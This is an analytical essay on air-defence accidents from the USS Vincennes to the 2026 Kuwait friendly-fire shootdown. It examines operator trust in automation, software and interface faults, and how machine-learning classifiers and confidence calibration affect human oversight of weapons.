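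The cadets in the 2025 experiment were shown an answer, so they could reject correct advice by keeping their own. The Vincennes crew had no such answer from Aegis, but they did have an altitude reading that should have made them doubt their identification, and they failed to use it. This is disuse in a broad sense, but there is little sign that they distrusted the system. They readily accepted a single misleading Mode II reading, which also came from the ship's equipment, and relied on it too much. A bias against automation could explain why they neglected the altitude reading, but not why they accepted the Mode II reading.

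### Correct data on a poor display

*Machine Failing*, an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. Its consoles showed a track's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in their head or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show the change directly.

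The airliner gained about 3,500 feet in roughly its last two minutes. An operator who looked at the console twice during the gunfight, 20 seconds apart, would have had to notice a rise of about 600 feet. The large displays in front of the captain could not show live altitude. Crowe defended the crew and the system, but he recommended looking into a way for those displays to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

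A missing indicator better explains why the error was hard to catch than how it arose. *Machine Failing* describes two possible origins, one of which is that someone read the aircraft's range as its altitude. According to Crist, the sailor reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, and he testified to making his reports at 11 miles, possibly 10, and nine. Anyone who mistook those ranges for altitudes in thousands of feet would have seen exactly that rate of descent. The match could be a coincidence, but misreading the range is a simple explanation that does not require the sailor to have imagined a falling aircraft.

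The other possibility is a confusion of track numbers. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, while another American ship, the USS Sides, called it 4131. Aegis may have automatically adopted the second number and given the first to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. If this happened, the crew believed the computer's data, so the false altitude was not a case of disuse.

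These accounts don't fully excuse the air defence adviser. The sailor's reports implied that the aircraft had come down from about 11,000 feet, when it was passing 12,000. One look at the right track would have exposed the contradiction, even without an indicator. But the display made a correct reading easier to overlook, and the investigation did not establish where the false reading came from. The Vincennes case is therefore good evidence that a crew under stress can fail to use correct data, but not that distrust of computers causes the failure.

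### USS Stark

The Vincennes crew had a recent reason to fear waiting too long. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's defences did not prevent the attack. This may have been disuse, but there are three different explanations, and each would need different evidence.

Distrust was to blame only if a working system warned the crew or was ready to fire, and they held it back because they doubted it. If the ship's peacetime posture was to blame, the crew may have trusted their equipment but believed they should not act against an aircraft from a country that was not at war with the United States. If detection failed, the crew had no correct output to reject.

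The Navy's response suggests that the problem on the Stark was posture. Crowe writes in his review of the Vincennes investigation that commanders received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to be shot at before responding. If the Navy had thought the crew doubted their sensors, it would more naturally have changed the training or the equipment. This evidence is only indirect, since a navy might also relax its rules after an attack that its sensors had missed. It does not support treating the Stark as an example of distrust in automation.

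The attack on the USS Stark shows that a restriction on firing can cause visible harm, and that the reaction to that harm can create the opposite risk of firing too readily. Fourteen months later, Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes was operating under rules that stressed his duty to protect his ship. Those rules may have been right for the Gulf in general, but they made it harder to justify waiting when an unidentified aircraft approached.

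### Taking Patriot out of the fight

After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only if the Air Force specifically authorised the shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that authorisation, and concludes that the order in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

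A headquarters ordered this disuse, so even a crew that trusted its system completely would have had to obey. The Air Force had reason to act, because Patriot had killed three allied airmen in less than two weeks and nobody had yet corrected the causes. A narrower order would also have been hard to write. Restricting only shots at anti-radiation missiles would have covered the mistake that killed the Tornado crew, but not the F/A-18 incident, in which the software had labelled the track as a ballistic missile. Leaving batteries free to engage ballistic missiles would have preserved Patriot's main purpose, but it would also have left aircraft at risk from the fault that had just killed a pilot.

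The case for the order depends on how many missiles commanders still expected. By then Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. If both had continued in the same proportion and authorisation had always come too late, the order would have let nine missiles through for every two aircraft it saved. That would be justified only if losing an aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. If Iraq had few missiles left, the order was much easier to justify, because coalition aircraft were still flying and at risk.

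Patriot did not need to engage any more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm. Hawley attributes this to luck. The outcome is not evidence that the order was wise, because if a salvo had come the next day, battery crews would have had to ask permission for each shot. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

### Supervising too closely in a saturation attack

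A crew with full authority to fire can still hold the system back. Hawley gives the example of operators who supervise too closely in a saturation attack and are overwhelmed. He treats this as the reverse of the over-trust he criticised in 2003, because the operators give the system less freedom than the situation requires.

The problem is queueing. Suppose 30 missiles come within range and must all be engaged within the same minute. An operator in semi-automatic mode who takes five seconds to check and approve each shot can approve only 12, so the other 18 get through even though every decision was correct. If the operator learns to check twice as fast, six still get through. By comparison, an operator who decided instantly but wrongly vetoed 5% of real threats, the rate assumed in the earlier raid example, would let through only one or two.

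In automatic mode, close attention does no harm as long as the battery keeps firing while the operator looks. The delay returns if the operator stops each engagement to check it. An operator trained after 2003 to question every label might do this out of caution, and the habit would be useful when many friendly aircraft are flying. During the raid, stopping to check would have almost the same effect as leaving some launchers on standby.

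More operators would shorten the queue if they could work on different tracks at the same time. Three operators could approve all 30 shots in 50 seconds. But if each shot also needed approval from one officer at headquarters, the queue would form there instead. The slowest step that every shot must pass through limits the rate of fire, so giving a battery more operators may not raise it at all if only one person can authorise firing.

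### Why disuse leaves fewer traces

When a missile gets through, investigators first have to find out whether anyone could have stopped it. In the earlier raid of 100 missiles, the software misses one and the operator wrongly vetoes firing at five. If interceptors then fail against 10% of the remaining 94, about nine more get through. The vetoes account for a third of the 15 missiles that arrive, but from the ground all 15 look like successful enemy attacks.

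Some of those missiles may land in empty desert or in the sea, and nobody may ever connect them with a veto, so the operator has no reason to think the veto was wrong. A crew that is too sceptical may therefore go on vetoing real threats for a long time without discovering its mistake, whereas a crew that fires at a friendly aircraft finds out from the terrible consequences.

However, counting every missile that gets through would exaggerate the problem. In 2003 Patriot batteries let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they would land, which was a sensible use of the system. Analysts could distinguish a decision like that from a needless veto only with a record of what the operators saw and why they held fire.

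Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If commanders share this tendency, they have less reason to investigate a missile that got through than a fratricide, and more reason to restrict a system after a fratricide than to loosen the restrictions later. The tendency has limits, since the Navy changed its rules after the attack on the USS Stark killed 37 of its sailors. Errors are most likely to escape notice when the damage is small or enemy action seems enough to explain it.

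Asking the crew afterwards is an unreliable way to find out what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account of the Vincennes shootdown with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing inside it. Three other members of the crew had supported the report of a descent. Without the tapes, the official account might have remained that an airliner had dived towards a warship. Investigators had the tapes examined because 290 people had died. When a veto appears to cause no harm, nobody has the same reason to check the recordings.

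Interception rates from the large missile and drone raids of 2024 to 2026 don't measure how often crews held their systems back, even though defenders faced many real threats in a short time. If 90% of missiles are intercepted, the other 10% may include some that the radar missed, some that interceptors missed, some that crews let pass on purpose and some that got through because an operator wrongly vetoed an engagement or approved it too late. The rate can also be high even when crews often hold their systems back, if the raid is small enough for a second battery to stop what the first let through.

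Kahn and colleagues describe reports that US Central Command used an AI-enabled system called Maven to speed up attacks on thousands of targets in Iran. Those reports concern choosing targets to strike, for which commanders had minutes, so they don't show whether air defence crews accepted or rejected warnings of incoming missiles. To measure disuse in these missile raids, an investigator would need the times at which each battery detected a missile, recommended a shot, received approval and fired. The records would also need to include missiles at which the battery never fired.

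## Failures that trust in automation does not explain

Operators can adjust their trust only on the basis of what they know. If neither the console nor any outside source shows that an output is wrong, a careful crew will make the same mistake as a careless one. In four cases between 1991 and 2026, a software fault, bad equipment or missing information may have mattered more than how far the crew trusted the machine.

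### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of all US service members who died in that war, according to *Machine Failing*. A Patriot battery was protecting the area but never fired at the missile. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software.

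Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from its last restart and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer stored only 24 binary digits of it. This made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by about 0.34 seconds.

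This mattered mainly because programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the code and not others, as the numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992. The software was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. Tracking depends on the interval between two detections, so the errors would have cancelled out if every part of the software had used the same conversion.

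After a first detection, the software predicts the region where the object will be next and accepts a second echo only from there. A missile at 1,500 metres a second covers just over 500 metres in 0.34 seconds. The predicted region was in the wrong place, so the software did not find the Scud there and dismissed the first detection as false.

The crew therefore had no warning to believe or doubt, and a more sceptical crew would have seen the same display. The crew needed to know that tracking got worse the longer the computer ran and that a restart of a minute or so would correct it. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to no more than about 41 metres.

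Specialists already knew about the problem and had written a software patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, found that a few days before the attack the Army had warned Patriot users about very long running times, but had not said how long was too long. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

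Leaving the computer on was misuse in the strict sense, but better-calibrated trust would have saved the barracks only if someone had first told the crew what not to trust.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Revolutionary Guards crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system mounted on a vehicle. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews were expecting a counterattack. The authorities had not closed the airspace to civil flights.

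Iran's Civil Aviation Organization traced the mistake to the radar, which the crew had not realigned with north after the vehicle last moved. Every direction on the display was therefore wrong by about 107 degrees. The airliner was flying roughly north-west, away from the airport, but the operator saw an object flying roughly north-east, approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to the command centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, the operator fired without the required permission, and then fired again.

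In this account, the system gave a wrong bearing, but the operator decided that the object was hostile. The software had not labelled it hostile, so the operator could not have trusted such a label too much. The operator did trust the bearing, although the crew had just moved their vehicle and so had some reason to check it. An alignment error also does not change range, height or speed. Those readings would have shown an object climbing steadily at an airliner's speed, unlike a cruise missile, the threat the Revolutionary Guards said the operator had in mind.

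A well-calibrated operator would therefore have doubted one reading while believing the others, and might have held fire. But that is hard to do in under a minute while expecting an attack. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. A working link to the command centre would have been a more dependable safeguard, because staff there could have checked the track against the airport's departures. Obeying the rule against firing without permission would also have been more dependable.

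Most of the evidence comes from Iran, which fired the missiles and denied responsibility for three days. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but in 2021 it criticised Iran's explanation as misleading and incomplete. No independent investigator has had the access needed to confirm the misalignment.

### USS Gettysburg

The evidence is better for the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired two missiles over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation.

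The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles and drones at the strike group that night, sooner than the crew had expected. A missile aimed at the carrier and a jet returning to it would both fly towards it, so the crew could not easily tell them apart by their direction of flight.

Two systems should have identified the jets as friendly. Link 16, a data network on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing symptoms that included out-of-date replies on the display and replies that the system failed to match with the ships' shared radar picture. The people on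 watch did not know that the IFF was faulty and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their displays as "unknown".

Knowing about the fault would have made the missing replies weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that one unidentified track in five is a missile and that a working IFF gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, and it raises the probability of a missile from 20% to 83%. If faults cut the reply rate to 50%, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability rises to 33%.

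Even if the chance of a missile were 33%, a captain might fire, because a missile hitting a ship could easily be more than twice as bad as losing a jet. But the captain would have much more reason to spend a few seconds asking the carrier whether any aircraft were still in the air.

This makes the Gettysburg the closest of the four cases to a failure of trust. The investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Better-calibrated trust would probably have changed the result, but the crew could not have calibrated it unless someone had told them about the faults. The failure reports did not go properly up the chain of command, and they did not reach the sailors reading the screens.

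Other sources of information failed too. TWZ reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots, and that the radar plane overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's mission. When commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to air defence, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. He therefore judged the tracks with a poor idea of which friendly aircraft should be in the air.

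The strike group was also slow to correct the mistake. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire after someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The investigation found that almost five minutes passed from the first report of the engagement without such an order, and by then both missiles had reached or passed their targets.

The Navy nevertheless held the ship's captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found his decision was not "prudent" given the information he had. They also concluded that he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems beforehand. That is a fair criticism of how he prepared his ship, but it is harder to fault him for the decision to fire, when they found he had "low situational awareness"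 and a team unable to help him regain it.

The short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. It leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults, so anyone who read only the summary would attribute the shootdown to human failures.

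### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM) said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

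Many people took "air defences" in CENTCOM's statement to mean a ground battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and used the case to warn about military AI. By then, a US official had told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at the American jets, according to a passage quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*. This may not contradict CENTCOM's statement, because a fighter can be part of a country's air defences.

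Other evidence suggests a fighter was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video in which an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E are close enough to appear in the same frame. The video is probably genuine but has not been confirmed. The damage suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind.

No official finding on the cause had become public by late September 2026. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft while its investigation continued, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, but this is not an official finding. The research service compiled its list from news reports and public statements, without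 access to classified assessments, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The Defense Department's own report to Congress of 14 September covered equipment losses from April to June, a period after the shootdown. Ten days later, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) still described the reasons for the misidentification as not fully explained.

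What the pilot knew is therefore uncertain. According to the Journal's account, relayed by Aktuálně.cz, radars picked up the F-15Es and someone judged them a threat before the pilot opened fire. Investigators were checking whether the IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned American routes and whether the two sides could communicate.

Kuwaiti forces were also on high alert. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar did not detect the drone and that it struck about 20 minutes after loudspeakers announced an "all clear". After missing an attack like that, defenders may become too quick to treat an unexplained track as the next one.

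Very little in the public record suggests that the pilot trusted automation too much. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the aircraft's "shoot" cue appears when the missile can reach the target, and that the pilot still has to establish whose aircraft it is. At close range the pilot could have done that by eye. The former pilot found the mistake hard to explain. He suggested that a ground controller might have directed the pilot onto the jets and that "he's seen what he wanted to see". That would be misplaced trust in a person, and he thought even this explanation bordered on implausible for three aircraft in a row.

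A pilot can misidentify an aircraft in plain view. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual check, killing 26 people. Better-calibrated trust in the radar or IFF might have helped over Kuwait if one of them misled the pilot, but it would have made no difference if a controller misled him or he misread what he saw.

### Ding's argument about how militaries buy software

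Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that many such accidents have their origins years before anyone operates the system. He blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in that order. Operators usually try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

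Ding describes three ways in which this causes accidents:

- Developers produce confusing displays and controls. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.
- Developers fail to foresee how crews will use the system. At Dhahran they assumed that crews would restart the computer often.
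- Known problems stay in the system because fixing them has become too hard. Patriot's trouble with IFF had appeared in training exercises before the shootdowns of 2003.

Two older theories trace accidents to a later stage, when the military is already using the system. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. Research on high reliability organisations finds that some crews run dangerous technology safely for years by deferring to experienced people and learning from small failures. Ding accepts that both help to explain accidents, but he thinks they miss the stage when designers make most of the important choices. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which estimated that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made during concept development.

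Users had little input into Aegis, for example. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had wanted a climb-or-descent indicator, recalled that the company sent the Navy its requirements document and got one meeting of a few hours. The General Accounting Office later found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the coming threats, so the tests revealed little about how a surprised crew would use the display. The Navy's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

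Dhahran is the best of the four cases for Ding's argument, because the fault was known and simple, and a fix existed but had not been installed. A developer who knew how crews used Patriot would have fixed the clock sooner. But Ding goes too far in saying that improving the Army's culture and structure could not have prevented the failure. The Army could have sent crews a clear message to restart every eight hours, which would have worked even with the faulty software.

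The Gettysburg case partly supports him. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the service has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies, according to TWZ. Navy officers also praised contractors for fixing the software quickly, which suggests that developers can respond to users when the Navy pushes hard enough. But sailors' reports of the ship's IFF failures stalled inside the Navy and did not reach their own commanders, so even a contractor eager to hear from users could not have learned much from the crew.

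Too little is known about the other two cases to test the theory. A Tor-M1 that could not fire until the crew had confirmed its alignment might have saved Flight 752, but there is no public evidence that crews had asked for such a feature or that developers had ignored them. Nobody has shown that software was at fault in the Kuwait case.

The argument also can't explain why an accident happened on a particular day. Developers built Patriot and Aegis by the waterfall method throughout, and both systems have successfully engaged real missiles. The method may still make accidents more likely, but Ding himself says they have several overlapping causes. He chose American cases partly because he could reach the records and the people involved. His one example of a more flexible approach is planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a task very different from deciding whether to shoot.

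### Whether interface, training and trust can be separated

The main reply to Ding is that a crew's trust depends partly on the design, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rival explanations. Operators learn how reliable a system is from what it displays, what instructors tell them and what happened on earlier watches. Crews learn to trust a system wrongly when its display shows an old IFF reply as if it were new. They also do so when their course never includes a failed IFF, even if the display is excellent.

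Ding supports his view with a quotation from Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares, who blamed testers, trainers and unit commanders as well as developers and engineers for the failings of Patriot crews. Only some of those people buy or write software. Trainers and commanders work with a system long after delivery and can make it safer or more dangerous, however well it was built. The quotation therefore supports the reply at least as well as it supports Ding.

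The reply can become too easy, however, because if everything belongs to one system, the explanation fits any accident and nobody in particular has to fix anything. It is more useful if investigators ask which change would have prevented the accident on its own. At Dhahran, either installing the patch or ordering regular restarts would have been enough, but a general warning about over-trust would not. On the Gettysburg, repairing the IFF might have been enough, and so might telling the watch that it was broken, which would have been much easier.

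Ding and his critics would still disagree about where to spend money first. If design faults are common and users can seldom work around them, the money should go first to involving operators in development. If most faults are survivable once crews know about them, faster warnings and better training will prevent more accidents per dollar. Four cases are too few to settle this, especially as two lack an independent or published finding.

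The table classifies each case by the cause whose removal would most clearly have prevented the outcome, and includes the 2003 Tornado shootdown for comparison. For the Gettysburg, the cause is missing communication, because nobody told the crew about the IFF fault and their trust in the IFF was reasonable without that warning.

| Case | Main cause | What the crew lacked | Would better-calibrated trust have changed the result? |
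|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Software fault | Any track of the missile, and a clear limit on running time | Only after a specific warning |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrong data, on Iran's account | A correct bearing and a link to the command centre | Possibly, if the operator had checked height and speed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Missing communication | Knowledge that the IFF was faulty and that jets were still in the air | Probably, once the crew knew of the fault |
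| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Unknown |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Misplaced trust | Knowledge of how broad the missile rule was | Probably |

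## What machine learning changes for the operator

The RAF board could trace the Tornado's "missile" label to written criteria, which a learned classifier does not have. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, warns that learned software also fails without the signs that operators came to recognise in older systems. Crews may therefore find it harder to know when to trust such software. The best evidence that crews already use it comes from Ukraine's small interceptor drones and gun turrets. There is much less evidence of its use in the large systems that fire at ballistic missiles and aircraft.

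### What is fielded, tested and announced

Software announced as "AI" may not have learned anything from data, because companies also use the term for written rules and for programs that search through possible plans.

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), now in service, links radars and launchers so that a crew can use one battery's radar to direct a shot from another's launcher. On 18 November 2026 a battery in South Korea became the first operational American Patriot battery certified on it, eleven months after Poland reached the same stage, according to Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), technical director of the Army office that manages the system, describes how IBCS combines sensor data into one air picture and picks the most effective weapon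 for each threat. He does not mention AI or machine learning.

Northrop Grumman, which makes the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), is more forthcoming. *Lighter, more mobile* (Barone, 2026) reports a company briefing that covered both automation and AI, but the executives' example was an operator who puts all ballistic missiles on automatic, which is a rule set by a person. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* reports that the company also wants to improve the system's AI. IBCS is therefore good evidence that automation has been fielded, but weak evidence that machine learning has.

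The only public support for two American aids that recommend weapons comes from company claims, and neither company gave an error rate. Northrop Grumman told Breaking Defense (2024) that it had finished formal testing of an AI upgrade to the Army's counter-drone command system, and that the Army would deploy it shortly. The company said the upgrade could produce an engagement plan in under a quarter of a second. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin tested a prototype for the defence of Guam in a simulated attack, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense*. Lockheed says the prototype examined hundreds of tracks and met every criterion.

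Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, is at an earlier stage. Its deputy director wants to encourage AI development and automate the command network (Breaking Defense, 2026), and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders also see a key role for AI. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked command software and new links between sensors and weapons, but that the Pentagon has not disclosed the design. Officials hope to field an early version by the end of 2027. In October 2026 a military task force was still working out how the shield would operate (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). When officials discussed AI-enabled fire control in 2025, they did not explain what it would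 mean in practice, although Defense One (2025) notes that target warning already has AI elements.

Official Israeli announcements show frequent upgrades but don't make clear what part machine learning plays. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* (2026) describes tests of the country's short-range system against rockets, cruise missiles and drones. The tests drew on lessons from the recent war. It refers to "technological enhancements", which could mean a learned classifier, a better radar or something else.

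The clearest official claim of current use comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which says its forces have more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, some of which detect and identify aerial targets (Unmanned Airspace, *Ukraine expands use of AI for counter-UAS and aerial threat detection*). One is a gun turret that detects drones and predicts their paths. In May 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said more than ten units had it (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones*).

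Ukrainian forces also use AI in drones that chase and destroy Shaheds, Russia's Iranian-designed attack drones. One manufacturer says it trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, and that dozens of interceptions out of thousands have used AI elements, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*. In a demonstration, an operator flew the drone until the software marked the target on the screen, then switched on automatic tracking and made the final decision. Fedorov has also announced a combat trial in which 95% of the engagement was automatic once the operator had chosen a target with one click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. That figure is the share of the process the software handled and does not measure how often it was right.

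### What the operator could check

The operator judges a different kind of output from each function. The table describes how a machine-learning version of each function would typically work, whether or not anyone has fielded one.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying tracks | Radar echoes, speed, height, flight path, sometimes camera images | A label, often with a confidence score | Flight plans, IFF replies, a different kind of sensor |
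| Fusing sensors | Detections from several radars or cameras | One track for each object | Which sensors contributed, and when |
| Ranking threats | Tracks, labels and a list of defended places | An ordered list | Time to impact and predicted impact point |
| Recommending a weapon | Ranked threats, launcher positions and remaining missiles | A weapon for each target | Range, stock and what the shot leaves undefended |
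| Assisting staff | Orders, messages, flight schedules, manuals | A written summary or draft | The original documents |

Classification matters most because the ranking and the recommended weapon both depend on the label. The label can also determine whether a person takes part in the decision. Brookings quotes an Army manual, current in about 2020, that allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. A Ukrainian drone operator can check a label more easily than a Patriot crew because the target is visible on camera.

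Sensor fusion can make a track look better supported than it is. If a friendly jet flies close to an incoming cruise missile and the software merges their tracks, the missile's track may carry the jet's IFF reply. An operator who sees only the merged track has no reason to doubt it, but one who looks at the separate detections would see the problem, if the console shows them. The evidence on machine learning in sensor fusion comes from research. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) describes experiments, some at the Air Force Research Laboratory, that use machine learning to convert data from different sensors into a standard format.

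IBCS changes what a crew must learn about its sensors even if it contains no machine learning. A crew that has worked with one radar for months may know which sector suffers from interference. It won't know this about a distant radar that supplies a track over the network.

Operators can check part of a threat ranking by arithmetic, because a missile's speed and distance give its time to impact. It is harder to check whether a power station should rank above an airfield. The Space Review argues that Golden Dome will encode rules for allocating its defences whether or not anyone debates them. If developers train a ranking program on past decisions, it may copy priorities that no commander wrote down.

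Software can recommend more weapon options than an operator has time to check. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour during the Air Force's DASH experiments. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an operator who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to check those for a single problem. In practice, operators would look at the few options the software ranked highest and rely on it for the rest. Lockheed says its Guam software selects shots using thousands of simulations. An operator can see that the recommended launcher is in range, but not whether saving a missile now will help ten minutes later.

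Language-model assistants, which read and write text, appear in the public evidence as tools for headquarters staff rather than for operators at the firing console. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes prototypes meant to process data quickly and inform commanders' decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the Maven system, which US forces used for strikes on Iran rather than air defence, included Anthropic's model Claude. The Air Force also plans to use AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

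An assistant could still affect a decision to fire. If it summarised the evening's flight schedule and left out two returning jets, the watch team might believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, as the crew of the USS Gettysburg did. A false statement in a summary may strike a reader as odd, but the reader could find an omission only by checking the schedule itself, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

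### A 95% score in two theatres

A classifier commonly produces its confidence score in two steps. It gives each possible answer a raw number, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. With raw numbers *a* for "hostile" and *b* for "friendly", the score for "hostile" is:

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the score is 95%. The conversion guarantees only that the shares add up to 100%. If a new type of drone resembles nothing in the training data, the software still divides 100% between the two answers, and it may give far more to one than the other.

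A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that 95% of the tracks scored at 95% are labelled correctly. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) uses a hypothetical example to explain how a score can fail this test. A model marks a Soviet-era tank driven by allied troops as hostile with 89% confidence because the tank's signature matches enemy profiles in the training data. The article is an opinion piece without test results, but its distinction between confidence and correctness is sound.

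Suppose developers check 200 tracks that their software scored "hostile, 95% confident" and find that 190 are hostile. The Army then sends the software to a new theatre, where only 140 of the next 200 tracks with that score are hostile. The last two rows of the table add the operator from the Iraqi example, who catches 80% of false alarms and wrongly vetoes 5% of real threats.

| | Testing | New theatre |
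|---|---|---|
| Tracks scored "hostile, 95%" | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile | 190 | 140 |
| Friendly | 10 | 60 |
| Share of labels that are right | 95% | 70% |
| False engagements after the operator's check | 2 | 12 |
| Share of approved shots that are right | 99% | 92% |

The screen shows the same score in testing and in the new theatre, but six times as many of the tracks with that score are friendly in the new theatre. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing a threat, a crew should fire only when the chance that the target is hostile exceeds 80%. A crew without time for a further check would therefore be right to fire on this score in testing but wrong to do so in the new theatre. If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm, firing at all 200 tracks there would cause 240 units, because 60 are friendly, while holding fire would cause 140, because the other 140 are hostile.

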